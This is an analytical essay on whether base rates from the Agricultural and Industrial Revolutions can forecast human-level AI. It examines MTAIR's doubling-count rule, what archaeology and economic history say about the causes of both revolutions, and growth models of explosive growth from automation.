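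MTAIR concedes that it may seem absurd to count a doubling of computing power as equal to a doubling of world output. World output takes more than two decades to double, while the computing power used for the largest AI systems has recently doubled in months. MTAIR responds that the earlier doublings also measured different things, population in one era and economic size in the next. If computing power now plays the same role, counting doublings of output could severely underestimate how fast the relevant input is growing, and counting doublings of computing power may be somewhat justified.

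MTAIR gives no numbers for this version, so this example relies on some assumptions. Davidson estimates that the price of computing fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, which is about 37 doublings of what a dollar buys. His count runs from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 that cost around $4.6 million to train. That rise in spending adds 22 doublings, for a total of 59. If the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since then, six more years add another 14 doublings. The total so far is roughly 70, not counting calculation by people and machines between 1840 and 1956.

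With a starting chance of 1/7, the chance for the next doubling is 1/(7 + 70), or 1.3%. Fivefold growth per year is 2.3 doublings, so the yearly chance is about 3%, ten times the figure for output.

| Measure used after 1840 | Doublings so far | Doublings per year now | Yearly chance now | Chance, as seen from 1840, of no success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2.8 | 0.014 | 0.15% | 68% |
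| World output | 7 | 0.043 | 0.3% | 46% |
| Computing power | 70 | 2.3 | 3% | 8% |

The one-dollar starting point is arbitrary but matters little. Starting at a thousand dollars would remove 10 doublings and raise the yearly chance only to about 3.5%. Future growth in computing power matters far more. If it continued at fivefold a year, the ten-year chance would be about 23%, but that would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase. If the fivefold growth lasted four years and computing power then doubled every two years, the ten-year chance would be about 14%.

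A longer slowdown would reverse the comparison. If the largest systems grew only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, the yearly chance would be less than 0.06%, about a fifth of the chance from counting output. This is because the 70 earlier failures would still count and new attempts would be rare. MTAIR notes that if computing power levels off, this version implies a high probability of a very long wait.

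### The cost of seventy failures

The last column of the table shows the main objection to the 3%. If the first doubling has a 1/7 chance of success under this rule, the probability of getting through n doublings without success is 6/(6 + n), which gives an even chance of success within the first six doublings. For 7 doublings of output, the probability of no success is 6/13, or 46%, so the wait so far is unsurprising. For 70 doublings of computing power it is 6/76, or 8%, so anyone who had believed this version from the start should be rather surprised that human-level AI isn't here already.

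Suppose someone initially thought the two versions equally likely to be right. What happened was nearly six times as probable under the version based on output as under the one based on computing power, so by Bayes' rule the output version should now get about 85% of the weight and the computing power version 15%. The weighted average is then about 0.7% a year, more than twice the chance from output alone but far below 3%.

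Davidson does something similar across all his forecasting rules and finds that it considerably reduces the weight on the most aggressive rules based on computing power or the number of researchers. MTAIR instead bases the choice on whether hardware drives progress in algorithms, without describing how the failures so far should affect the answer.

Starting the count later avoids most of the penalty. Davidson considers the hypothesis that nobody could build AGI before they could afford to run something like a human brain for two weeks, long enough to test and debug it. He estimates that this would take about 10^21 calculations. GPT-3's training used 300 times as many, so on the growth assumed above there have been only about 22 doublings since that point. The chance of getting through those doublings without AGI is 21%, and the yearly chance of AGI now comes out at 8%.

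But MTAIR chose 1840 so that the third wait, like the second, would begin where the previous one ended, and a later start breaks that pattern. A forecaster who starts at 10^21 calculations is relying on a theory of what AI requires and takes only the number 1/7 from the two revolutions. It isn't obvious why a rate per doubling of the ancient economy should apply to computers from that point on.

It might be better to drop the one-for-one exchange. In his own calculation, Davidson estimates how many doublings of computing power are equivalent to one doubling of the total research effort on AI. He uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 5.5 doublings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that period, so he takes 5 as his central value. He doesn't make a similar comparison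 with world output, and MTAIR proposes a conversion only for its other reference class, the research projects.

We could choose an exchange rate that makes the lack of success so far unsurprising. If ten doublings of computing power count as one doubling of output, the 70 doublings become 7, and the chance of no success so far rises back to 46%. The yearly chance is then 1.7%, still more than five times the figure for output. Computing power has recently grown much faster than its average since 1956, so even after a generous conversion, more doublings occur per year now than before. This is probably the best argument for some version of MTAIR's substitution, but it doesn't justify a particular exchange rate, because we can't infer one from the two revolutions.

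### What became of the calculation

MTAIR doesn't seem to have developed this part of the model much further. Soon after the calculation appeared, a team member wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or formally collected experts' estimates. In 2022, the model still began with analogies and general prior beliefs about AI, and the software could take in probability estimates, according to the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*.

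The project later modeled a different question, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The model's main structure comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, with historical comparisons kept as a check on that argument. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about a successor project called AMTAIR, lists a base rate for transformative technology as one of these comparisons. Users of the model judge how strongly such considerations point to catastrophe and choose how much weight to give that judgment. The two revolutions are therefore something users bear in mind rather than part of an explicit calculation, which avoids false precision but leaves no calculation for readers to check.

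The thesis chapter criticizes MTAIR's method as a whole. It estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, and objects that the models went out of date and were laborious to revise. This is less of a problem for the base rate than for most of the model, since updating it means changing one number in a formula. A limitation that MTAIR acknowledges is more serious here. The model's structure contains no loops, so it handles feedback poorly, and it leaves out the possibility that AI short of human level speeds up the economy. If that happened, output would double faster, and the yearly chance of human-level AI would rise even if the chance per doubling stayed the same.

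In the LessWrong comments on *phase transitions and agi*, one reader of the Metaculus essay argued that Kremer's theory supports faster growth from AI better than a sequence of growth modes does. If AI can replace workers, more AI can make up for slowing population growth, and the old acceleration can resume. Another reader expected a new phase that would last for some number of doublings and then run into diminishing returns, but agreed that the history of economic growth is a relatively weak reason to expect transformative growth within the next hundred years. MTAIR's rule, which gives an 18% chance of any kind of transition by 2100, also gives little reason to expect such growth unless computing power replaces output as the measure.

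## Did economic size bring about the two revolutions?

MTAIR counts doublings of output on the assumption that economic growth, or something that grows along with it, brings the next transition closer. Many of the explanations archaeologists and economic historians give for the two revolutions have little to do with the size of the world economy.

### Three ways size could matter

If faster growth was possible all along, it is puzzling that the economy didn't grow that fast earlier. The simplest answer Hanson finds in existing models is that a new way of growing isn't possible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. He also suggests a version that involves luck, in which the number of chances each year to discover a new way of growing is proportional to the current scale of the economy.

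Counting doublings instead assumes that every doubling has the same chance of a transition. Suppose output doubles every century and there is a 50% chance of a transition within six centuries. The table shows the chance of a transition in each century if none has happened before it.

| Century | Output at the start | Equal chance per doubling | Chances proportional to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 1% |
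| 2 | 2 | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 16 | 11% | 16% |
| 6 | 32 | 11% | 30% |
| 7 | 64 | 11% | 51% |

If output doubles every century and chances of a transition are proportional to output, the sixth century contains slightly more chances than the first five combined. The middle 80% of the probability then spans about 4.5 doublings of output, compared with 19 if every doubling has an equal chance. This is why Hanson can say that his version with luck also predicts a transition roughly when the economy reaches some predetermined scale.

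The two assumptions also have different implications for slow growth. If the yearly chance is c × Y, where Y is output, and output grows at rate g, the expected number of transitions in a doubling that starts at Y is c × Y/g. Slower growth raises this number because the economy spends more years at each size. If growth stopped, there would still be a chance of a transition every year under this assumption, but none if the chance depended on doublings, because output would no longer double.

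### Farming began in many places

People in at least eleven regions domesticated plants or animals independently, according to *Let’s go fishing*, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* puts the number as high as 19. The earliest domesticated cereals are about 12,000 to 11,000 years old, and most of the other origins followed within seven or eight thousand years. Each region began with its own local plants, which is why these origins seem to be independent. In eastern North America, people grew sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash thousands of years before maize arrived from Mexico.

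These origins all fall within the last 4% or so of the history of *Homo sapiens*. The first of them are even closer together when measured in doublings of world population. In Kremer's table, population rises only from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, about a third of a doubling. People in the Near East, China and Mexico all began to cultivate plants in that time, though nobody had during the two doublings between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC. A constant chance per doubling would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

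World output is an unlikely cause for another reason. Foragers in Mexico had no contact with the Near East, so growth in the Near East couldn't have given them ideas, tools or customers. Any common cause had to affect people who had no contact with one another, and climate is the obvious candidate.

*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it. Ice cores from Greenland show that the ice-age climate was dry and could change sharply within a decade or two. Sediments off the coast of California record swings in water temperature of about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since it ended. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Learning to live mainly on a few plants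 takes many generations, and the climate would have changed again before people had finished.

The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* cites a finding that plants of the type that includes wheat grow about half as much at 180 parts per million as at 360. The rise at the end of the ice age was much smaller, so it probably helped early farmers less than this comparison suggests.

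After the climate became stable about 11,600 years ago, a group that got more food from the same land could support more people and displace its neighbours, which is why Richerson and colleagues call agriculture "compulsory". The process was slow and uneven, and foragers in California and Australia kept their way of life until Europeans arrived.

### Population pressure and its timing

The best-known rival explanation starts from population. The archaeologist Mark Cohen argued that foragers slowly filled the world, ran short of food and turned to plants that took more work. Richerson and colleagues object that shortages would have developed much too early. They use the logistic equation, a standard model of growth under a limit:

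dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the number of people the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. The time it takes to go from a fraction a of the limit to a fraction b is

T = (1/r) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]

At 1% growth a year, a population needs about 920 years to go from 1% to 99% of what the land can feed. At that rate, 10,000 people would take about 1,400 years to fill an Old World that could feed 100 million. But people with modern abilities had lived there for some 30,000 years before farming began. On this model, they had been short of food for nearly all that time, so population pressure can't explain why farming began when it did.

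This objection doesn't affect Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions. Richerson and colleagues themselves think that invention was the slow step, and that people in the Near East took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary foraging to village farming. Once the climate allowed farming, a larger population might have shortened that time.

The climate account also has problems. The last warm period before this one began about 130,000 years ago, and nobody farmed then. Richerson and colleagues reply that people didn't yet have modern abilities and that the climate may have been less stable, though they admit the evidence for instability is mixed. *Let’s go fishing* adds that, according to newer finds, people were already cultivating wild cereals during the ice age. Andrea Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, points out that some areas near the Equator had a suitable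 climate for tens of thousands of years without anyone inventing farming.

Matranga attributes the start of farming to changes in the Earth's orbit that increased the temperature difference between summer and winter. Foragers began to store food for the lean season and settled near their stores, which made it easier to learn to farm. In his worldwide data, an extra 8°C of difference between summer and winter is associated with adopting farming about 1,000 years earlier. This would explain why the tropics adopted farming late, but the cause still lies outside the economy.

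### Tests of the two accounts

Regional evidence is mixed. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (Weitzel and Codding, 2016) uses radiocarbon dates and site counts as a proxy for population, and finds significant growth in the thousand years before domestication there. This fits the view that population pressure led to domestication. But *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* reports that cultivation there began in a time of plenty, which fits the opposite view that people experiment when they have food to spare.

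The broadest test covers 12 centres where agriculture originated. *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018) reports that researchers modelled how the population density of recent foraging societies depends on factors such as the productivity of the environment and the distance to the coast, then applied the model to past climates going back 21,000 years. In all 12 centres, conditions were improving and the land could support more people when farming began.

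This seems to favour size as a cause, since denser populations can share and improve ideas. But the model estimates how many people the land could have supported, not how many lived there, and it derives most of the change over time from the climate. A better climate would have supported more people and also improved conditions for crops, so the two could rise together even if population had no effect on farming. Conditions also improved across much of the world after the ice age, which makes improvement in every centre less surprising. The researchers also acknowledge that the model can't show whether the first farmers lived in the comfortable settlements or on their edges, according to *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* in Cosmos.

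Genetic evidence might show whether the ancestors of farmers already outnumbered those of foragers before farming began. *An earlier revolution* finds that estimates of the two populations' sizes began to diverge about 20,000 years ago, well before farming. The paper presents a larger population among the farmers' ancestors as only one possible explanation, because changes in how groups mix can look like changes in their size.

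Farming may not have had a single cause. *Unravelling domestication* (2025) argues that no one cause can account for it in settings as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) proposes another test: whether farming tended to begin where people had run out of large animals to hunt. A positive result would suggest that human activity played a larger part, but through local hunting rather than world output.

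The main difficulty with counting doublings is that farming began in all eleven regions at about the same time. If the end of the ice age set the date, the number of doublings before farming doesn't show how much growth a transition needs. Counting the regions as eleven separate successes wouldn't help, because a shared trigger makes them closer to one event. It might be safest to leave farming out and use only the 8.4 doublings between the two revolutions.

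### Four landmasses cut off by the sea

The best evidence that size mattered is a natural experiment identified by Kremer. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas, which flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact among the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If each region started with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions started with more people. They should then have advanced faster if Kremer's theory is right.

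By 1500 the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and calendars. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania's lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If starting population made no difference, all 24 possible orders would be equally likely, so the chance of this one would be 1 in 24. Kremer adds Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, which lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

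He also used his growth equation to predict population density. His prediction for the Old World matches the actual figure exactly because he chose the equation's main constant to fit it.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density from Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
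| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation correctly predicts similar densities for Australia and Tasmania despite their very different sizes. For the Americas, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density. Kremer can raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but he calls the assumptions behind the whole exercise heroic.

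A society may also need a minimum population, at least to keep its skills. Archaeological finds show that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this loss mathematically and concluded that the island's population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next (Discover, *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*).

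The odds of 1 in 24 are weaker evidence than they look, because the regions differed in much besides population. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997) stresses that Eurasia had most of the large domesticable animals, and that crops spread easily along its east–west axis. A larger landmass tends to have more useful species as well as more people, so the ranking can't separate the two explanations. In addition, more than half of Australia is desert, which could have held back farming whatever the population.

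*Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) argues more directly against this link: for most of human history, sub-Saharan Africa had more people than Eurasia or the Americas, yet farming began later there than anywhere else. Kremer's comparison doesn't show this because it treats Africa and Eurasia as one region. However, Birchenall infers past population from genetic diversity, a kind of evidence that Garfinkel largely abandoned as unreliable.

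Even if we accept Kremer's result, it supports chances proportional to population more than an equal chance per doubling. His larger regions had an advantage from the start, before any of them had gone through a doubling. They went through more doublings later, but on his theory those resulted from better technology.

### Why Britain and not China

Size explains even less about where industry began. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1750, and as Garfinkel pointed out, China had about thirty times as many.

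Economic historians have therefore looked for something special about Britain. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to build machines that saved labour by burning fuel. The first steam engines used so much coal that they were worth using mainly at the mines. Once engineers had improved them, they also paid in countries with lower wages and more expensive coal, and industry spread. Allen's explanation depends on labour having been expensive, but Jane Humphries and other historians dispute how well paid ordinary British families were.

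In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr explains the Industrial Revolution through ideas. European scholars came to believe that knowledge of nature could improve everyday life. They shared their results across borders, and those who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. Britain also had many skilled craftsmen who could turn ideas into working machines. This helps explain why improvement continued after the first inventions, whereas cheap coal alone might have produced a single burst of growth. Mokyr's explanation is harder to test, because nobody has a good measure of how much a society believed in progress.

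Others emphasise institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament enough power to hold the Crown to its promises, which made lending and investing safer. But the Dutch Republic had protected investors long before 1688, and it didn't industrialise first. Good institutions may have been necessary, but they don't seem to have been enough.

Oded Galor's unified growth theory gives size a larger role than the other main theories do. Matranga summarizes Galor and Weil's version as continued population growth spurring new technology and investment in education. In this theory, a growing population slowly speeds up invention until education becomes valuable. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each, so economic growth begins to raise incomes instead of population. This resembles a minimum scale, because the change comes once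 technology is advancing fast enough, and population is one of the things that speed it up.

Kremer recognises that China is a problem for his theory. He suggests that people in poor, crowded countries may invent less because they are poor. Suppose land earns a third of all income, so that doubling the population lowers income per head by about 21%. If each person's chance of inventing something is proportional to the square of income per head, the doubled population still produces about 26% more inventions in total. It produces fewer only if the chance rises faster than the cube of income per head, which Kremer seems to regard as a demanding condition. Poverty alone is therefore an unlikely reason for China's slow progress, and he accepts that institutions may explain most of the difference between countries.

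He expects population to matter over very long periods and for regions that share technology, not for individual countries. His example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. British inventors likewise relied on Continental science and tried to compete with Indian cotton. The relevant population was probably much larger than Britain's, though perhaps not the whole world's. For early farming it was the population of a single region, and today it is nearly everyone in the world, so world output measures something different at each revolution.

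Kremer also finds some sign of a break around 1800 when he uses only data up to 1960. He thinks it plausible that social changes made each person more inventive, or that a group of related inventions arrived together. Either would mean that size alone can't explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution.

Size may still have mattered. Industry was unlikely to begin in any particular country with 1% of the world's people, and one surprising result is weak evidence against a theory that gives only probabilities. The people who proposed the British explanations also had the advantage of knowing the outcome. Allen and Mokyr may well explain why industry began in Britain in the 18th century, while a large and well-connected population explains why it could begin somewhere within a few centuries of that date.

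### A cause, a correlate or a clock

If the chance of a revolution is proportional to population, the relevant measure is person-years, the number of people alive summed over every year; if it is proportional to output, the measure is the total value of everything ever produced. The table compares both with doublings, using Kremer's population figures, De Long's output and income figures, and recent growth. The last two columns apply MTAIR's rule for updating after failures, taking the average of the first two waits as the starting estimate and assuming future growth of 3% a year. The results are arithmetic on published figures and do not appear in any of these sources.

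| What to count | 300,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 10,000 BC to 1750 | Since 1750 | Chance of no third transition so far | Chance of one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output | 2.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 41% | 3% |
| Person-years | 590 billion | 715 billion | 650 billion | 50% | 6% |
| Total output (1990 dollars) | 200 trillion | about 350 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 9% | 26% |

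The world has produced about five times as much since 1750 as it did during the waits for the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions combined. If the chance of a transition were proportional to output, a third would probably have happened by now. That it hasn't is strong evidence against this version, which gives by far the highest forecast.

Person-years fit surprisingly well, because the two earlier waits are almost the same length when measured this way. Starting the count at one million BC would add about 300 billion person-years to the first wait and change the forecast very little. The match may still be a coincidence. The ancient figures are largely guesses, and the count treats all foragers as one group, though most of them could never have exchanged ideas. If only people in contact with one another should count, the first wait was much shorter than the second.

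How a forecaster should use any of these counts depends on how output relates to transitions. Output might be a cause, for instance because richer societies can pay for more research. Faster growth would then bring the next transition closer, and a long slump would delay it. The two revolutions provide little evidence for this, because until the 19th century output grew mainly when population did.

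Output might instead rise along with the real cause without contributing to it. The number of people in contact with one another is a good candidate for the cause of the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps for what determined how quickly people learned to farm once the climate allowed it. If so, counting output works only while output grows in step with that number, which it no longer does. The resulting error in a ten-year forecast is roughly the gap between 3% and 6% in the table.

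The third possibility is that output is useful for comparing eras but had no connection with what caused the revolutions. This is probably true of farming if climate determined when it began. Leaving farming out changes the forecasts only slightly, to 2.6% for doublings and 5.8% for person-years, but they then depend on the Industrial Revolution alone. If output had no connection with the causes of that revolution either, there is no particular reason to expect the rate per doubling to stay the same.

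Economic size seems to fit the evidence best as a correlate of the Industrial Revolution, not its cause. A larger connected population probably made the revolution more likely, while prices, ideas and institutions had more influence on when and where it began. Over longer periods, it therefore matters whether a forecast counts doublings of the world economy or person-years. With 3% annual growth, counting doublings gives a 20% chance of a third transition between 2027 and the end of 2100. Counting person-years, with an average of 10 billion people alive, gives about 36%. If the world economy stopped growing, the first figure would fall to zero, but the second would stay the same as long as the population did.

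## Would human-level AI be a third transition of this kind?

Counting doublings or person-years can at most give the chance of another change in economic growth. Using the count to forecast the invention of human-level AI also requires assuming that the next transition would come from human-level AI and that human-level AI would cause a transition. Either assumption could be true without the other. Cheap fusion power might start a new era of growth before human-level AI arrives, and machines that can do any office job might leave world growth at 3% a year.

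Let T be the yearly chance of a transition of any kind and H the yearly chance of human-level AI. A fraction q of transitions would come from human-level AI, and human-level AI has a probability r of producing one. Transitions caused by human-level AI then occur at a rate of T × q, which must equal H × r, so

H = T × q/r

Halving MTAIR's ten-year chance from 3% to 1.5%, to allow for transitions with other causes, assumes that r, the probability that human-level AI produces a transition, is 1. If r is 50%, the chance goes back up to 3%. Davidson's ceiling of 1 in 130 a year also assumes that r is 1. If r is 30%, the ceiling would be 1 in 39 a year.

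The two fractions are probably correlated, because anyone who doubts that AI would change growth should also expect it to cause fewer transitions. Both have to be estimated from economics and from what AI can do, since neither can be estimated from the two revolutions.

### Membership by definition

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the second claim by defining "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition on the scale of the two revolutions, which makes r equal to 1 by definition for such AI.

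Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is to be able to do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. The third is for a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself. Karnofsky says neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the earlier one.

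The condition about jobs concerns only what AI systems can do, so someone could check it without growth figures. Human-level AI would probably meet it. Karnofsky judges that a transition would then be "quite likely", and he bases that judgment only slightly on the historical record.

"Transformative" is also a looser term than "human-level". A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might greatly speed up technological progress without being able to do most jobs. AI could therefore cause a third transition before it reaches human level, which lowers q.

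Other candidates for a third transition lower q further. Karnofsky lists much better control of human biology, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and social science good enough to redesign institutions. In 2016 he didn't think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years, because AI was advancing fast and he knew of no clear obstacle. He also thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could make almost any of them arrive sooner. Under his detailed definition, a revolution in biology worked out by AI scientists would count as caused by AI, so a forecaster has to decide how to attribute such cases before choosing q.

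Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood its definition of transformative AI, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far less dramatic. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers mean a change on the scale of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformation to prevent this confusion. They rank the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions above electricity, and also discuss nuclear weapons, which irreversibly changed a single domain, war.

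A forecaster who mixes up these levels will use the wrong base rate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations: steam power in 1770, steam-driven factories and railways in 1825, electricity and engines in 1860, mass production in 1930, and computers in 1980. That is about one every 50 years, or about 2% a year, compared with MTAIR's 0.3%. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity should start from the higher figure, and can't cite the rarity of the two revolutions as a reason for doubt.

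### How machines could restart the old loop

Whether human-level AI would change growth depends on why growth is limited now. A standard formula for output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and labour stays the same, output rises by only 23%, because there aren't enough people to run the extra machines. If both double, output doubles. Investment can buy more machines but not more people, and since birth rates fell, extra output no longer increases the population as it did for most of history.

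Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Firms could build more labour in the same way that they build more capital, and the formula becomes

Y = A × K^β

Here K includes the machine workers, and β is 1 if doubling all of it doubles output. The machines could also do research, which raises A. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take their estimate of how much from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%, or 2^0.32. Doubling capital, machine workers and research together therefore multiplies output by

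2^(β + 0.32)

If β is 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by two and a half. People can invest the larger output, so the next doubling of inputs comes sooner, and growth is hyperbolic. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is more than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. In today's economy, only capital and research can grow through investment, so the exponent is 0.3 + 0.32, or 0.62. Doubling both then raises output by 54%, and growth fades unless something else, such as a growing population, sustains it.

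### What the growth models require

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson argues that this loop could produce explosive growth, with AI systems in place of the extra people. He adds that models designed for the steady growth of the past century usually predict explosive growth too, once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. He also argues that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise, because growth has risen a great deal before for reasons economists don't fully understand. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report his tentative probability as 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI existing.

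Few economists seem to have shared this view. In the most recent expert survey Davidson found, every respondent was at least 90% sure that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey didn't mention advanced AI or the long-run record, though, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their calculations leaves out research altogether and asks how cheap a machine worker would have to be for output to grow by 30% a year. With s as the share of output that people invest, they find that the cost has to be below

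s^(10/7) × $150,000

A computer that does 10^15 calculations a second, one estimate for the human brain, would cost about $15,000. At that price the economy needs to invest about 20% of its output, a normal rate for Western countries.

The growth rate depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. In this model, growth is inversely proportional to that cost raised to the power of 0.7, so if the software needed ten times as much computing as the brain, the same economy would grow by about 6% a year. A machine worker that cost $60,000 to build might still undercut a human employee over several years, but growth would be only about 11%. For explosive growth, AI therefore has to be much cheaper than a person as well as equally capable.

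The model also assumes that machines can do all the work in the economy. The usual definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks, so plumbing, nursing and construction would still need people until capable and affordable robots existed.

In the newest of these models, the conditions for explosive growth are easier to meet. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors whose discoveries help one another. Automating research strengthens this technological loop and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where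 the growth curve becomes infinite.

Trammell and Korinek emphasise production instead. In their review of the economic literature, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not. The two results are compatible, because the simulation also includes the economic loop and some automation outside software. But they imply different things to watch for. If the simulation is right, growth could take off while people still did most of the world's work.

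### The size of the change

Growth of 30% a year is ten times today's rate and doubles output every 2.6 years. The table compares this with the averages for the two revolutions from De Long's series and with Hanson's forecast of a next growth mode.

| Change | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Revolution | 140,000 years | 1,400 years | 100 times |
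| Industrial Revolution | 1,400 years | 40 years | 35 times |
| Explosive growth | 23 years | 2.6 years | 9 times |
| Hanson's next mode | 6.3 years | 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times |

By this measure, explosive growth of 30% a year would be a smaller change than either revolution. It would double the economy every 2.6 years, whereas another 35-fold speed-up from today's rate would double it every eight months. Hanson's pattern implies doubling times 60 to 107 times shorter than 2.6 years. Evidence that AI could produce 30% growth therefore doesn't support Hanson's forecast, and doubts that an economy could double in two weeks aren't reasons to doubt 30% growth.

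Explosive growth would still be hard to leave out of the class if it lasted, because twenty years of it would multiply output by as much as all the growth since 1750. A rise in growth from 3% to 6% is harder to classify. It would matter greatly to anyone alive, but it would only return the world to the growth it had in some years of the 1960s. A forecaster who counts that rise as a transition makes r much larger, but is then comparing AI with events that were far bigger.

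### What could hold growth back

Suppose people still have to do a tenth of all work, the rest becomes free, and the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Everyone moves into that tenth, and output rises tenfold and then stops rising. At 30% growth a year, this would take about nine years, so it would be a temporary boom rather than a new era of growth.

Economists call this a Baumol effect: the tasks that are hardest to improve come to dominate the economy. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), thinks it would persist even if machines could do everything, because people spend more on human service as they get richer. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour. Erdil and Besiroglu think such objections often underestimate AI that really can substitute for people. Davidson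 and colleagues find that slow tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing fast enough. In the example, the remaining tenth would have to keep shrinking. Human-level AI would automate the cognitive part of that tenth. Physical work would take longer, and so would jobs that the law or customers reserve for people.

Hammond also doubts the returns to research, citing the finding by Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The figure of 0.32 comes from the same work and already allows for that decline, but Hammond expects the figure to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. If it did, and β stayed at 1, growth would stop accelerating but continue at whatever rate cheap machine workers could support, which might still be 30%. Growth would fall only if β were below 1.

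He thinks it would be, since each additional worker of any kind eventually adds less. He also objects that increasing returns in one business don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the whole economy, because a better way to make pizza doesn't help anyone make hamburgers. More broadly, he objects that the prediction is too sensitive to the exponent, since growth fades if it is slightly below 1 and output goes to infinity if it is slightly above. The exponent of 1.32 leaves some margin, but nobody has measured either part of it in an economy run by machines.

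Faster research might also run into practical limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* notes that standard models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many researchers there already are. But ten thousand copies of a chemist can't all usefully work on one month-long experiment. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual empirical case for one is weaker than it looks. Easy discoveries may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. Many observers think today's agents reach only the low-hanging ones.

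Land, energy and raw materials must eventually limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some of these limits could matter, but complain that people who cite them rarely calculate when they would take effect. A shortage that appeared only after output had grown a hundredfold would still allow 17 years of explosive growth. Hammond adds that people have only 24 hours a day to consume things. This seems a more convincing limit on how much growth would improve lives than on growth itself, because measured output also includes factories, computers and research.

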